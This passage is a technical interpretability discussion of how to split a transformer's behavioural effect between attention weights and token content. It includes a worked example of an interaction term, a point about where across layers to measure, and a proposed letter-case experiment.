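Suppose capitals raise a token's attention weight from 0.1 to 0.3 and its match from 1 to 2. Its contribution, the product of the two, rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Changing the weight alone would add 0.2 and changing the match alone would add 0.1, so the remaining 0.2 appears only when both change. An experimenter who copied the new weight into the original run would credit attention with 40% of the effect, while one who copied the new match first and then the new weight would credit it with 80%. Both calculations are valid,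 and reporting both would show how much of the effect depends on the two changes together.

When an effect passes through several layers, how much of it we attribute to attention weights rather than content also depends on where we measure it. Editing a query in one layer changes only the attention weights there, but the altered head output then changes the values in the next layer. We would attribute the whole effect to the weights if we went by what changed first, but much of it may be due to content if we go by what the last few heads carry.

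On these terms, query steering works through attention weights, because changing a query directly affects nothing else. Vectors added to the residual stream can work largely without moving attention, as those for refusal seem to. For ordinary prompts, it is mostly unknown how much of the effect comes through attention weights, because changing a word changes both keys and values, and the studies of letter case and forbidden concepts held neither fixed. Letter case would be a good place to start. For answers that have the same number of tokens in capitals as in lower case, a researcher could run the capitalised question with the attention patterns from the original one and see how much of the gain in accuracy remains.
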